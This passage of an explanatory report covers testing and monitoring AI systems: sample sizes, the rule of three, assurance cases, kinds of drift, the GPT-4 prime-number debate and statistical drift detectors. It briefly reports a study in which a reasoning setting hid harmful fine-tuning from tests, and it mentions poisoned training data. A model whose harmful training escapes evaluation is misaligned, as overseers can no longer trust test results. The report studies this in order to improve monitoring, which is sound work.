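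If the testers reported results separately for each condition, owners can partly correct for an unrepresentative test. They can multiply the recall in each condition by the share of missions expected in that condition, then add up the products. Suppose the vehicle finder finds 95 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 50 per cent in fog, and that vehicles are equally common in both. If a tenth of the test photographs were foggy, its overall recall in the test was 90.5 per cent. If six missions in ten will be foggy next month, the owner should expect a recall of 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50, or 68 per cent.

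This calculation needs a measured figure for every condition, so it could not have estimated performance in snow if nobody had tested in snow. When a condition is untested, the owner can instead limit the claim to the conditions that were tested. "It works over desert" remained a reasonable description of Maven throughout, but it is of little use to a commander whose next operation is in the Philippines.

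### Errors in the judging

Maven's developers also struggled to establish what the right answers were. They first had volunteers from the armed services label the images, but the volunteers were inconsistent, according to Manson, and some became so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Several companies then took over, with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

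Wrong labels limit what a test can show. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will score only 95 per cent, and no number of extra photographs with equally poor labels will show whether a system is right 99 per cent of the time. Independently relabelling a sample can at least show how common the errors are.

Even with correct labels, the testers may compare the wrong things. Maven's team found it hard to say whether the algorithms were better than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Its members also considered the comparison unfair, since an algorithm can search far more territory than a person and pass what it finds to an analyst for checking. For example, suppose an analyst has time for 100 photographs, each showing one vehicle, and finds 84 of the vehicles. A program that finds 60 per cent of the vehicles in 10,000 similar photographs finds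 6,000. The analyst has higher recall, but the program may be more useful, provided it doesn't produce more false alarms than the analyst can check.

In an Air Force experiment reported in 2025, the easiest measurement, speed, favoured the machine. The task was to choose which aircraft and weapons to use against a target and to draw up a plan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an algorithm produced a plan in 10 seconds, while a human took 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the algorithm's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

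The algorithm finished almost 100 times faster in the experiment, but that did not make it almost 100 times better, because a finished plan was not necessarily correct. A fairer measure would be the time needed to reach a plan that an experienced planner accepts, including time spent checking and repairing the algorithm's version. Errors in how outputs are judged are often easier to correct than unrepresentative test conditions, because testers can judge the recorded outputs again.

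### Between the tested points

Of the premises, learned models seem most likely to violate the remaining one, because a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output.

Random sampling can estimate a model's failure rate even if the model doesn't treat similar inputs alike. Opinion pollsters choose people at random and use the share of the sample that supports a candidate to estimate the share of the population, without assuming that neighbours vote alike. Similarly, if testers pick photographs at random from those the system will process on missions, the failure rate in the sample estimates the failure rate on missions, however irregularly the failures are scattered.

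The arithmetic is simplest when a system passes every trial. Let p be the chance of failure on each trial and n the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

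p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, a tester can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent, while a claim of "below 1 in 10,000" needs about 30,000. The 95 per cent refers to the reliability of the method. A system that failed 1 per cent of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time.

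If the system fails once during testing, the tester needs about 475 trials in total, rather than 300, to support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. The owner also has to consider how often people will use the system, because at 5,000 photographs a day, a failure rate just under 1 per cent still means almost 50 failures a day.

For a system that fails often, like the vehicle finder, the number of trials determines how precise the estimate is. A recall of 93 per cent measured on 200 vehicles has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 89 to 96 per cent, which isn't quite enough to establish that the system meets a contract requiring 90 per cent. With 2,000 vehicles, the interval shrinks to about 92 to 94 per cent.

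All these figures assume independent trials, and photographs from a drone are rarely independent. Suppose 300 clean photographs come from 10 flights, 30 from each, and that light and terrain change so little during a flight that the detector would succeed or fail on all 30 together. The testers then have only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 26 per cent. Most real cases lie between full independence and full dependence within a flight. Adding flights would usually help more than taking more photographs on each flight.

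Random sampling also gives only an average failure rate. That rate can be below 1 per cent even if the detector misses every white truck, as long as white trucks are rare. An opponent who discovers this can paint all the trucks white, and the old sample then no longer represents the conditions of use. The rule of three also does not apply directly to a plan like the 13 combinations of conditions, because testers choose those for coverage rather than to reflect how often each occurs. An owner needs both a deliberate search for weaknesses and a random sample to estimate how often they cause failures.

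### How far would a car have to drive?

In the best-known use of this arithmetic, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of test driving are needed to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, in the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers.

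Kalra and Paddock treated this as a minimum, since real cars would sometimes have fatal crashes. They also calculated the distances needed to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent and to show that cars were 20 per cent safer than people. The second distance gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
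|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate this rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20 per cent below this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the second row are much larger because precision depends on the number of failures observed. Estimating a rate to within 20 per cent takes about (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or 96, failures, and at the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

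Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before the public used them, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommended other methods, such as simulation, along with pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

Google's project became the robotaxi company Waymo, which has since collected much of this evidence by carrying passengers. On its *Safety Impact* page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It counts 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 per cent below the human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 per cent, which works out at about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

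The mileage is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock required for a fleet with no deaths, but it doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than people. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and it covers city streets rather than all American roads. Its human benchmark is also about five times the RAND report's national figure of 77 injuries per 100 million miles (0.77 per million). The two differ partly because Waymo counts crashes rather than injured people, adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, and corrects for crashes that people don't report to the police. These adjustments are reasonable, but the conclusion depends on them.

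An independent study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles also found that the cars crashed less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published it in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than people driving in the same places, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. An owner who had tested only in Phoenix would have overestimated the reduction elsewhere.

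The full study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the driverless vehicles it examined. This limit reflects the earlier premise about the test article. Waymo has almost certainly changed its software many times over 271.3 million miles, so no single version has a record that long. Waymo can reply that injury rates have stayed low across those versions, which is some evidence that its process for changing the software is sound.

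Kalra and Paddock were therefore right about testing before release, and their suggestion of learning from limited real use has worked well for injuries. Doing the same with the vehicle finder would be harder, because a crash leaves damage that people notice and report, whereas a truck that the detector misses may leave no record. The system might also fly only a few hundred missions in a war, against an opponent who is trying to defeat it.

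### From a test score to an assurance case

The US Department of Defense is similarly pessimistic about testing alone. In its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, it writes that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". It cites the size, opacity and sensitivity to small changes that make learned models hard to review, as well as outputs that are unpredictable in practice and depend in complicated ways on the training data. Rapid configuration changes add to the difficulty. These problems weaken the case for generalising from particular tests to the judgments that engineers and buyers need to make.

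Ordinary software isn't tested on every possible input either, but a tester who can read the program can see which inputs it treats alike and test a few from each group. For example, a program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs and treats nearly all of them alike. A learned model offers no such grouping, so the guidebook's argument still applies to it. The argument is strongest against tests that rely on interpolation and weaker against random sampling, which can still give an unbiased estimate of average performance for a frozen model in known conditions.

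The guidebook's proposals include involving testers from the start of development, using formal methods alongside physical tests, and writing testable requirements. It also recommends that testers help decide how troops will use the system. For the vehicle finder, that might mean a rule that analysts don't rely on it in fog.

Someone must decide whether the different kinds of evidence from this work justify fielding the system. Kapusta and colleagues propose an assurance case for this purpose, which they define as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, showing that a stated claim is true. Their top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers support that claim with arguments and evidence, including results from security, safety and performance tests.

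Suppose the owner of the vehicle finder wants to claim that version 2.1, over farmland in daylight, finds at least 90 per cent of uncamouflaged vehicles. The evidence is a test in which it found 93 per cent of 2,000 vehicles. The argument has to defend all four premises, and a hypothetical case might do so like this:

| Premise | Supporting evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The fielded system is the test article | Matching file fingerprints and settings, and the same boxes on 1,000 photographs | A new camera or a retrained model |
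| The test conditions represent use | Mission logs with the same mix of weather, terrain and vehicles as the test | A move to another country |
| The testers judged the outputs correctly | Two people labelled a sample independently and agreed closely | Trucks on a test range that both labellers missed |
| Behaviour between tested points is similar | A random sample of photographs from many separate flights, plus a search for weak spots | A type of vehicle that the detector nearly always misses |

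Writing the argument down can expose gaps between what different specialists check. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose security team looks for ordinary software vulnerabilities while a safety board checks that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both teams may approve the robot without checking whether a misleading pattern in front of its camera could cause a dangerous movement. A claim that the whole robot is safe needs evidence on that point, so a reviewer has a reason to ask for it.

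An assurance case can be persuasive even when the system is bad. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. That confidence can be misplaced, particularly when the developer wrote the argument and everyone is in a hurry to field the product. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them give only the appearance of assurance. The best defence of the method is that a written argument gives an independent reviewer specific reasoning to challenge, which a score of 93 per cent does not.

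Richard and colleagues, who studied AI agents for military command, found that the documented evidence doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Narrower claims can still succeed if the methods behind them mature. Where nobody can produce the evidence before fielding, they recommend setting expiry conditions and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, the case for the vehicle finder might expire at the first snowfall, and the named officer would then have to decide whether the unit could keep using it while testers collected winter photographs.

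## What drift is and how it arises

Snow is only one of many changes that could make the vehicle finder's test results a poorer guide than they were. Researchers describe changes in the outside world with probability notation, in which X is the input, here a photograph, and Y is the correct answer, here whether it shows a vehicle. P(X) describes the mix of photographs that the system receives, and P(Y) describes how common each answer is. P(Y | X), read as "the probability of Y given X", is how likely each answer is to be correct for a particular photograph. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, give the usual names for changes in the three:

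| Name | What changes | Example for the vehicle finder |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), while P(Y \| X) stays the same | More of the photographs are hazy |
| Label shift | P(Y) | The opponent withdraws most of its trucks |
| Concept drift | P(Y \| X) | The opponent sets out decoy trucks |

Real changes often combine these. Winter puts snow in the photographs and may also take vehicles off the roads.

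The Pentagon's operational test office has described drift differently, as something that can occur in a model's behaviour when real-world data deviate from the training data (Alexander, 2023, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*). But data can differ from the training data on the first day of use, before anything has drifted, and the description leaves out changes to the system. To find out whether test results still hold, an owner should compare the current system and conditions with those in the test.

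### More haze, fewer trucks

Suppose the detector gives the right answer on 95 per cent of clear images and 60 per cent of hazy ones. In the test, 80 per cent of the images were clear, so its overall score was

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 per cent.

Then the dry season fills the air with dust, and 70 per cent of the images are hazy:

0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5 per cent.

The score has fallen by 17.5 points, although the model is unchanged and performs as well as before on each kind of image. As in the earlier fog example, the owner can forecast the new score from the share of hazy images, but the forecast will be too high if the haze is also thicker than in the test.

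Label shift can do similar damage without changing what a truck or a field looks like. If the opponent withdraws most of its trucks, false alarms continue but correct reports become rarer, so precision falls, as it did over nearly empty farmland.

### Decoys

Decoys change how often "truck" is the right answer for a truck-shaped object. Suppose an area contains 100 truck-shaped objects, all real trucks, and the detector finds 90. The opponent then adds 100 plywood copies that look identical from above. The detector now reports 180 trucks, of which 90 are copies. Its recall is still 90 per cent, but half of its reports are wrong.

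The haze calculation can't predict this drop, because it assumes that the correct answer for a given image hasn't changed. The archive of labelled photographs is now misleading too, because a model trained on it learns that everything with this shape is a truck. If the decoys look identical to trucks in the photographs, retraining won't help, and the owner needs another source of information, such as an infrared camera that shows whether an engine is warm. If the photographs show a slight difference, such as a lack of tyre tracks, a retrained model may learn to detect it. Whether a decoy causes concept drift in the strict sense therefore depends on what the camera records.

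### Changes in the system and its use

A system can also change while the world stays the same. The owner may install a new version of the model, a new sensor or new software for running the model. If the model is a language model, someone may rewrite its prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request.

Hospitals have some of the best records of such changes. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. For two of them, the weekly count fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the text description attached to a series of scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them and stopped sending them to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the technical architecture had cut the algorithm off. Doctors were getting no results from either model, although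 the models themselves had not deteriorated.

Updates to a sensor's software can also affect a model's performance. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested breast-cancer models on ultrasound images and found that some performed well on images from the updated software while others did not.

A setting that operators adjust to save money can affect whether a test detects drift. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small language models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers to the test questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. A difference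 appeared only at 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The result shows why testers should record the reasoning setting as part of the test article, although it doesn't show how often such drift happens in products, because Kaplan caused it deliberately and in small models.

People can also change how they use a system. At the Mayo Clinic, activity around one algorithm rose suddenly because a new user who wanted kidney-stone results was clicking on body-composition results by mistake. Richard and colleagues treat the reliance of operators in military command on a system as a separate performance variable. For example, the vehicle finder's analysts might review every box in the first month and hardly any by the sixth. The model would make the same errors as before, but more of them would reach the commander.

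### Telling drift from chance

A fault present from the start is not drift, even if nobody noticed it for a year. A single strange input is not drift either. The detector may miss a truck on a ferry because its training data included no examples of one, but that miss is little evidence that conditions have changed. If trucks start crossing by ferry every day, the mix of inputs has changed and the same failure becomes a symptom of drift.

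Chance variation is harder to rule out. Suppose the detector finds 93 per cent of 200 vehicles in one month and 90 per cent of another 200 in the next. If the trials are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. If the percentages were the same but each month had 2,000 vehicles, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. The owner should investigate the gap in the larger samples before reading much into the gap in the smaller ones.

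Language models add another source of variation, because they can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent after extra training. With 1,000 answers in each test, that would be a rise from four misaligned answers to nine, which could easily be luck. Kaplan proposes a null test, in which the tester samples the same unchanged model twice and compares the results. Any difference must come from the model's randomness or the grader's errors, so it shows how large a change has to be before it suggests that the model itself has changed.

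### Opponents and feedback

Seasonal change is comparatively easy to prepare for because it comes back every year, so an owner can collect winter photographs this year and expect them to be useful next year. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found forecasting models whose errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle. When they trained a weather model on three months of data instead of a full year, its errors became more strongly seasonal and peaked higher.

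An opponent chooses changes because they harm the system, and can choose new ones after the owner responds. Detectors of AI-written text face this problem. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a detector with a fixed boundary between "human" and "AI" always fails against someone who can move AI text across it. In the paper's experiments, a detector could separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly if its training examples were current, but getting such examples quickly enough was difficult. An army that needs labelled photographs of a new camouflage net has a similar problem, but its opponent will also try to stop it from taking them.

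Drift can happen quickly in computer security. Some malicious software generates large numbers of internet domain names through which to contact its controllers, and defenders train models to recognise these names. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three such detectors on names from later years. Those trained on 2023 data began with fairly low error rates but deteriorated rapidly within one or two years, as attackers changed how they generated the names.

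An opponent can also feed a system false information. Kapusta and colleagues mention deceptive data supplied to a military decision aid and poisoned training data. If developers retrain the vehicle finder on mission photographs, the opponent can influence the next version by choosing what to park in view of the camera.

The system's own outputs can cause drift even if the opponent does nothing. Suppose there are 80 trucks in the open and 20 under trees, and the detector finds 95 per cent of those in the open and 40 per cent of those under trees. On the first flight it finds 84 of the 100. If the army then destroys every truck it has found, 4 remain in the open and 12 under trees. At the same rates, the detector will find only about 54 per cent of these on the next flight, because most of them are under trees. The true figure would probably be lower, since trucks it missed once are likely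 to be harder to see than others in the same kind of place.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists economic cycles, regulation and feedback from a model's decisions among the causes of changing data in credit, fraud detection and healthcare. Feedback can also distort the evidence of how well a system works. If a hospital's model warns that a patient will need intensive care, and the staff treat the patient in time to prevent it, the records show a false alarm. Similarly, if a drone's detector finds a truck, but the crew hears the drone and drives away, whoever checks the site later may think the detector made a mistake.

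### How common is degradation?

The best-known figure comes from Vela and colleagues, who found that performance degraded over time in 91 per cent of 128 model-dataset pairs, covering four standard types of model and 32 datasets. They trained each model on a year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a later date, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training. They repeated this for 20,000 combinations of dates and delays.

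The 91 per cent figure mostly describes two kinds of forecasting, because 15 of the 32 data sets concerned flight delays at American airports and 11 concerned share prices. None involved photographs or language models. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide to using AI in pathology, rightly warns that the figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will deteriorate.

The models Vela and colleagues tested degraded in different ways. Some became gradually worse. Others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly, while a different type of model stayed accurate on the same data. In some cases the typical error hardly changed but the errors became much more variable, so an owner who monitored only the average error would miss the change. The researchers had deliberately chosen data without abrupt changes, and they conclude that AI "aging" is a separate phenomenon that data drift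 can trigger but not fully explain.

This conclusion seems too strong. A frozen model always computes the same function, so if its average error has really risen, something about the inputs or the correct answers must have changed. But the study does show that the change can be too subtle to notice in the data, and that one model may be far more sensitive to it than another.

Holzinger and Colletti compared kinds of model more systematically. On three tasks, they trained each model on data up to a certain date and tested it on later data. One task was to tell male from female students in 37,921 American yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The best image models averaged about 93 per cent accuracy on portraits from the period they had trained on and 79 per cent on later ones, a loss of nearly 14 points. The simplest model lost only about 7 points, from 69 to 62 per cent. The better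 models had probably learned details, such as hairstyles, that separated the sexes well in one period but later went out of fashion.

In a second task, predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, the models that fitted the training period best again deteriorated fastest. But in a third, sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points on their performance measure over periods between 2000 and 2025. Holzinger and Colletti sensibly advise against choosing a model on its initial accuracy alone, but the best yearbook models still performed far better on average than the simplest one, even after their larger losses. An owner who retrains often may still prefer the model that deteriorates faster.

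Studies of hospital systems come closer to real use. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. Its measures included AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, and the calibration slope. For AUROC, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The calibration slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

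| System's task | AUROC before use | AUROC after six months or more | Slope before use | Slope after six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Supporting diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Predicting outcomes from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The systems could still rank patients fairly well, but the risks they reported became less trustworthy. For the deterioration and sepsis models, the slope fell below 0.9 within the first six months, while the AUROC dropped by only 0.01. This matters because staff act when a risk crosses a fixed threshold. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. The study covered only four systems from one organisation, so it can't establish that these data problems usually matter more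 than changes in the patients, but they are clearly worth monitoring.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict hospital admission using emergency visits in Western Australia from 2016 and 2017, then tested it, without retraining, on 455,496 visits from the next six years (*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*). The patients' complaints and histories changed considerably, but the model's AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly above its starting value of 0.860. However, its forecasts of daily bed needs were off by an average of 7.4 beds, at a hospital that admitted about 60 patients a day. The error had been almost zero on the 2016–2017 data, but the researchers had built the model on those data, so the comparison probably exaggerates the decline in accuracy. Retraining every six months cut the error to 4.0 beds.

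The model was still good at identifying which patients were likely to need a bed, but less good at estimating how many beds to prepare. Whether it still worked well enough depends on what the hospital needed it for.

Other models have lasted well. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong hospital records from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The AUROC was 0.85 with the oldest training data and 0.88 with the newest, so ten-year-old records were nearly as useful as recent ones for ranking patients by risk. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) examined forecasts of computing demand in 16 series of measurements. It found that errors rose suddenly on some machines, in one case between weeks 20 and 25, but found no general gradual decline.

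Degradation is therefore common enough that an owner should expect it, but models do not degrade at a standard rate. Yearly retesting, for example, would have been needlessly frequent for ranking patients in Hong Kong and too infrequent for the malware detectors.

### Did ChatGPT get worse?

The most widely discussed case of drift involved only a change in the system. In July 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version had correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of 500 primes, and the June version 2.4 per cent. The questions and their correct answers were the same for both versions, so a change in P(X) or P(Y | X) could not explain the fall.

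In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted that every number in the test was prime, so the correct answer was always "yes". They therefore tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always called these prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. They argue that neither version was really testing for divisors. The model had switched from habitually guessing "prime" to habitually guessing "composite", which looked like a collapse in ability because the original test contained only primes.

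The researchers then added 500 composites of their own. The revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that between March and June GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. Always answering "composite" would score 50 per cent on this test, so GPT-4's June figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. Its March figure fits less well. If the March version still got 97.6 per cent of the primes right, it must also have got about 70 per cent of the composites right, whereas always answering "prime" would have got none of them right.

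Both tests were reasonable, but they used different kinds of composites and so measured different things, which probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95 per cent of the composites in that range have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise many easy composites, such as even numbers, but tended to answer "prime" when the factors were large.

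Chen and colleagues also found a likely reason for the fall. Their prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version usually replied with only "yes" or "no", averaging 3.9 characters. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 points but barely changed the June version's.

The other tasks gave equally mixed results for GPT-4:

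| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted "happy numbers" (a number puzzle) correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Wrote code that ran as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that ran once surrounding text was removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answered opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Directly answered questions it was supposed to refuse | 21% | 5% |
| Answered medical-exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
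| Answered multi-step factual questions correctly, using a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Chance can't account for changes this large. Chen and colleagues gave the opinion survey twice to each version of GPT-3.5. Between runs of the same version, 2.8 per cent of answers differed for March and 7.0 per cent for June, whereas 27 per cent differed between the March and June versions.

The code results best illustrate Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability, what a model can do, and behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. The June version wrote better programs but wrapped them in formatting marks that a computer could not run. Anyone reading the answers would have seen an improvement, but a product that ran them directly would have failed nine times out of ten. The reverse happened on the factual questions, where the March version sometimes found the right answer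 but phrased it in a way that the surrounding software could not read.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study gave no good evidence of lost capability. They also accepted that a change in behaviour can do just as much harm to a product built around the old behaviour. In a talk that October, they said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability. An owner can often adjust the prompts with little effort, but only after discovering that the behaviour has changed.

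Providers still change models behind an unchanged name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and research assistants graded the replies. The researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API and under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The name ended in "latest", so OpenAI had not promised a fixed version. But a developer who ran only the earlier test would have had no results describing the model's behaviour two months later.

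Kirgis and colleagues also compared the programming interface, which most researchers use, with the chat window that the public uses. The older ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the programming interface as in the chat window, although OpenAI's documentation describes the programming-interface version as a way to evaluate the chat model. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison used 14 opening prompts and the graders agreed only moderately. Still, a tester who records only "ChatGPT-4o" omits the date and the interface, either of which could change the result.

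## Detecting drift in a fielded system

Kirgis and colleagues ran the same test twice, two months apart, and found that ChatGPT-5 had changed how it responded to delusional users. The owner of a fielded system can plan such comparisons in advance. They record a baseline, meaning the system's performance at acceptance and its normal variation from week to week, and compare later results with it. *Testing and Evaluation*, the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's page for Pentagon teams preparing to use AI, includes a self-assessment question on whether they have tools and processes for continuous monitoring.

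The choice of tool depends mainly on whether the owner ever learns which outputs were right.

### A control chart for errors

Factories use control charts to notice when a machine has gone out of adjustment. An inspector takes a sample at regular intervals, plots the share of faulty items and investigates any point beyond a limit. In SAS's *PCHART Statement*, part of the manual for a widely used statistics program, the default limits lie three standard errors (the typical size of the chance variation in that share) either side of the centre line.

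Suppose the vehicle finder made an error on 10 per cent of images in its acceptance test, and an analyst now labels 100 randomly chosen mission images each week. The standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points,

so the alarm limit is 10 + 3 × 3, or 19 per cent. If the true error rate rises to 15 per cent, the detector makes half as many errors again as before. But the weekly figure will now vary around 15, and it will pass 19 in only about one week in eight. On average the owner will wait nearly eight weeks for an alarm.

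With 400 labelled images a week, the standard error halves to 1.5 points and the limit falls to 14.5 per cent. A rise to 15 per cent then trips the alarm in about six weeks out of ten. The owner could instead keep labelling 100 images and lower the limit to two standard errors:

| Images labelled each week | Alarm limit | Chance of an alarm each week at 15% error | Average wait | False alarms if the error stays at 10% |
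|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% (three standard errors) | 13% | 7.6 weeks | One in about 14 years |
| 100 | 16% (two standard errors) | 39% | 2.6 weeks | One in about 10 months |
| 400 | 14.5% (three standard errors) | 61% | 1.6 weeks | One in about 14 years |

Lecture notes from Auburn University give a false-alarm rate of about 27 in 10,000 samples for three-sigma charts. Half of those false alarms fall above the upper limit, which gives the 14 years in the table. These figures are calculated as if chance variation followed a bell curve, and with 100 images the actual false-alarm rate is somewhat higher.

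The owner must therefore choose between a longer delay, more false alarms and a larger labelling bill. If an alarm only takes an analyst a day to check, one false alarm a year is worth accepting to cut the wait by two thirds. If an alarm means withdrawing the system from a unit that depends on it, the owner may prefer to pay for more labels. In either case, the images should come from many flights, because 100 images from one foggy afternoon could trigger the alarm by themselves.

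### Adding up small excesses

A control chart judges each week separately, so five weeks at 15 per cent count for no more than one. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954, carries the excess forward:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − k)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is this week's error percentage and k is a reference value, usually halfway between the baseline and the rate the owner wants to detect. For a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, k is 12.5. Weeks with an error percentage below k lower the sum towards zero, and the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a limit h.

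With 100 images a week, setting h at 9 gives about the same false-alarm rate as the three-standard-error chart. Suppose the detector's weekly errors are 14, 16, 13 and 17 per cent. The sum goes to 1.5, 5, 5.5 and then 10, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week, although no single week reached 19 per cent. On average, this chart needs a little over four weeks to detect a rise to 15 per cent, about half as long as the control chart, and it needs no extra labels. However, the owner must decide beforehand what size of rise matters. A lasting rise to 12 per cent stays below the reference value and could go unnoticed for a long time.

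### Detectors for continuous streams

Some systems receive correct answers one at a time rather than in weekly batches. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate p since monitoring began and its standard error s. It remembers the values p<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>min</sub> from the moment when p + s was lowest, and then applies two limits:

- Warning: p + s ≥ p<sub>min</sub> + 2s<sub>min</sub>
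- Drift: p + s ≥ p<sub>min</sub> + 3s<sub>min</sub>

Between the warning and the alarm, the owner can start saving recent examples for retraining.

Because p covers the whole history, DDM is slow to detect drift that follows a long stable period. Suppose the vehicle finder has made errors on exactly 10 per cent of 1,000 images and then starts making them on 15 per cent. DDM needs about 700 more images to declare drift. If the change comes after 10,000 images instead, it needs about 1,400 more. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a later version, RDDM, which uses the same limits but discards outdated results.

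Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results and splits it into an older and a newer part. It signals drift if the two average error rates differ by more than

ε = √( (1/2m) ln(4|W|/δ) )

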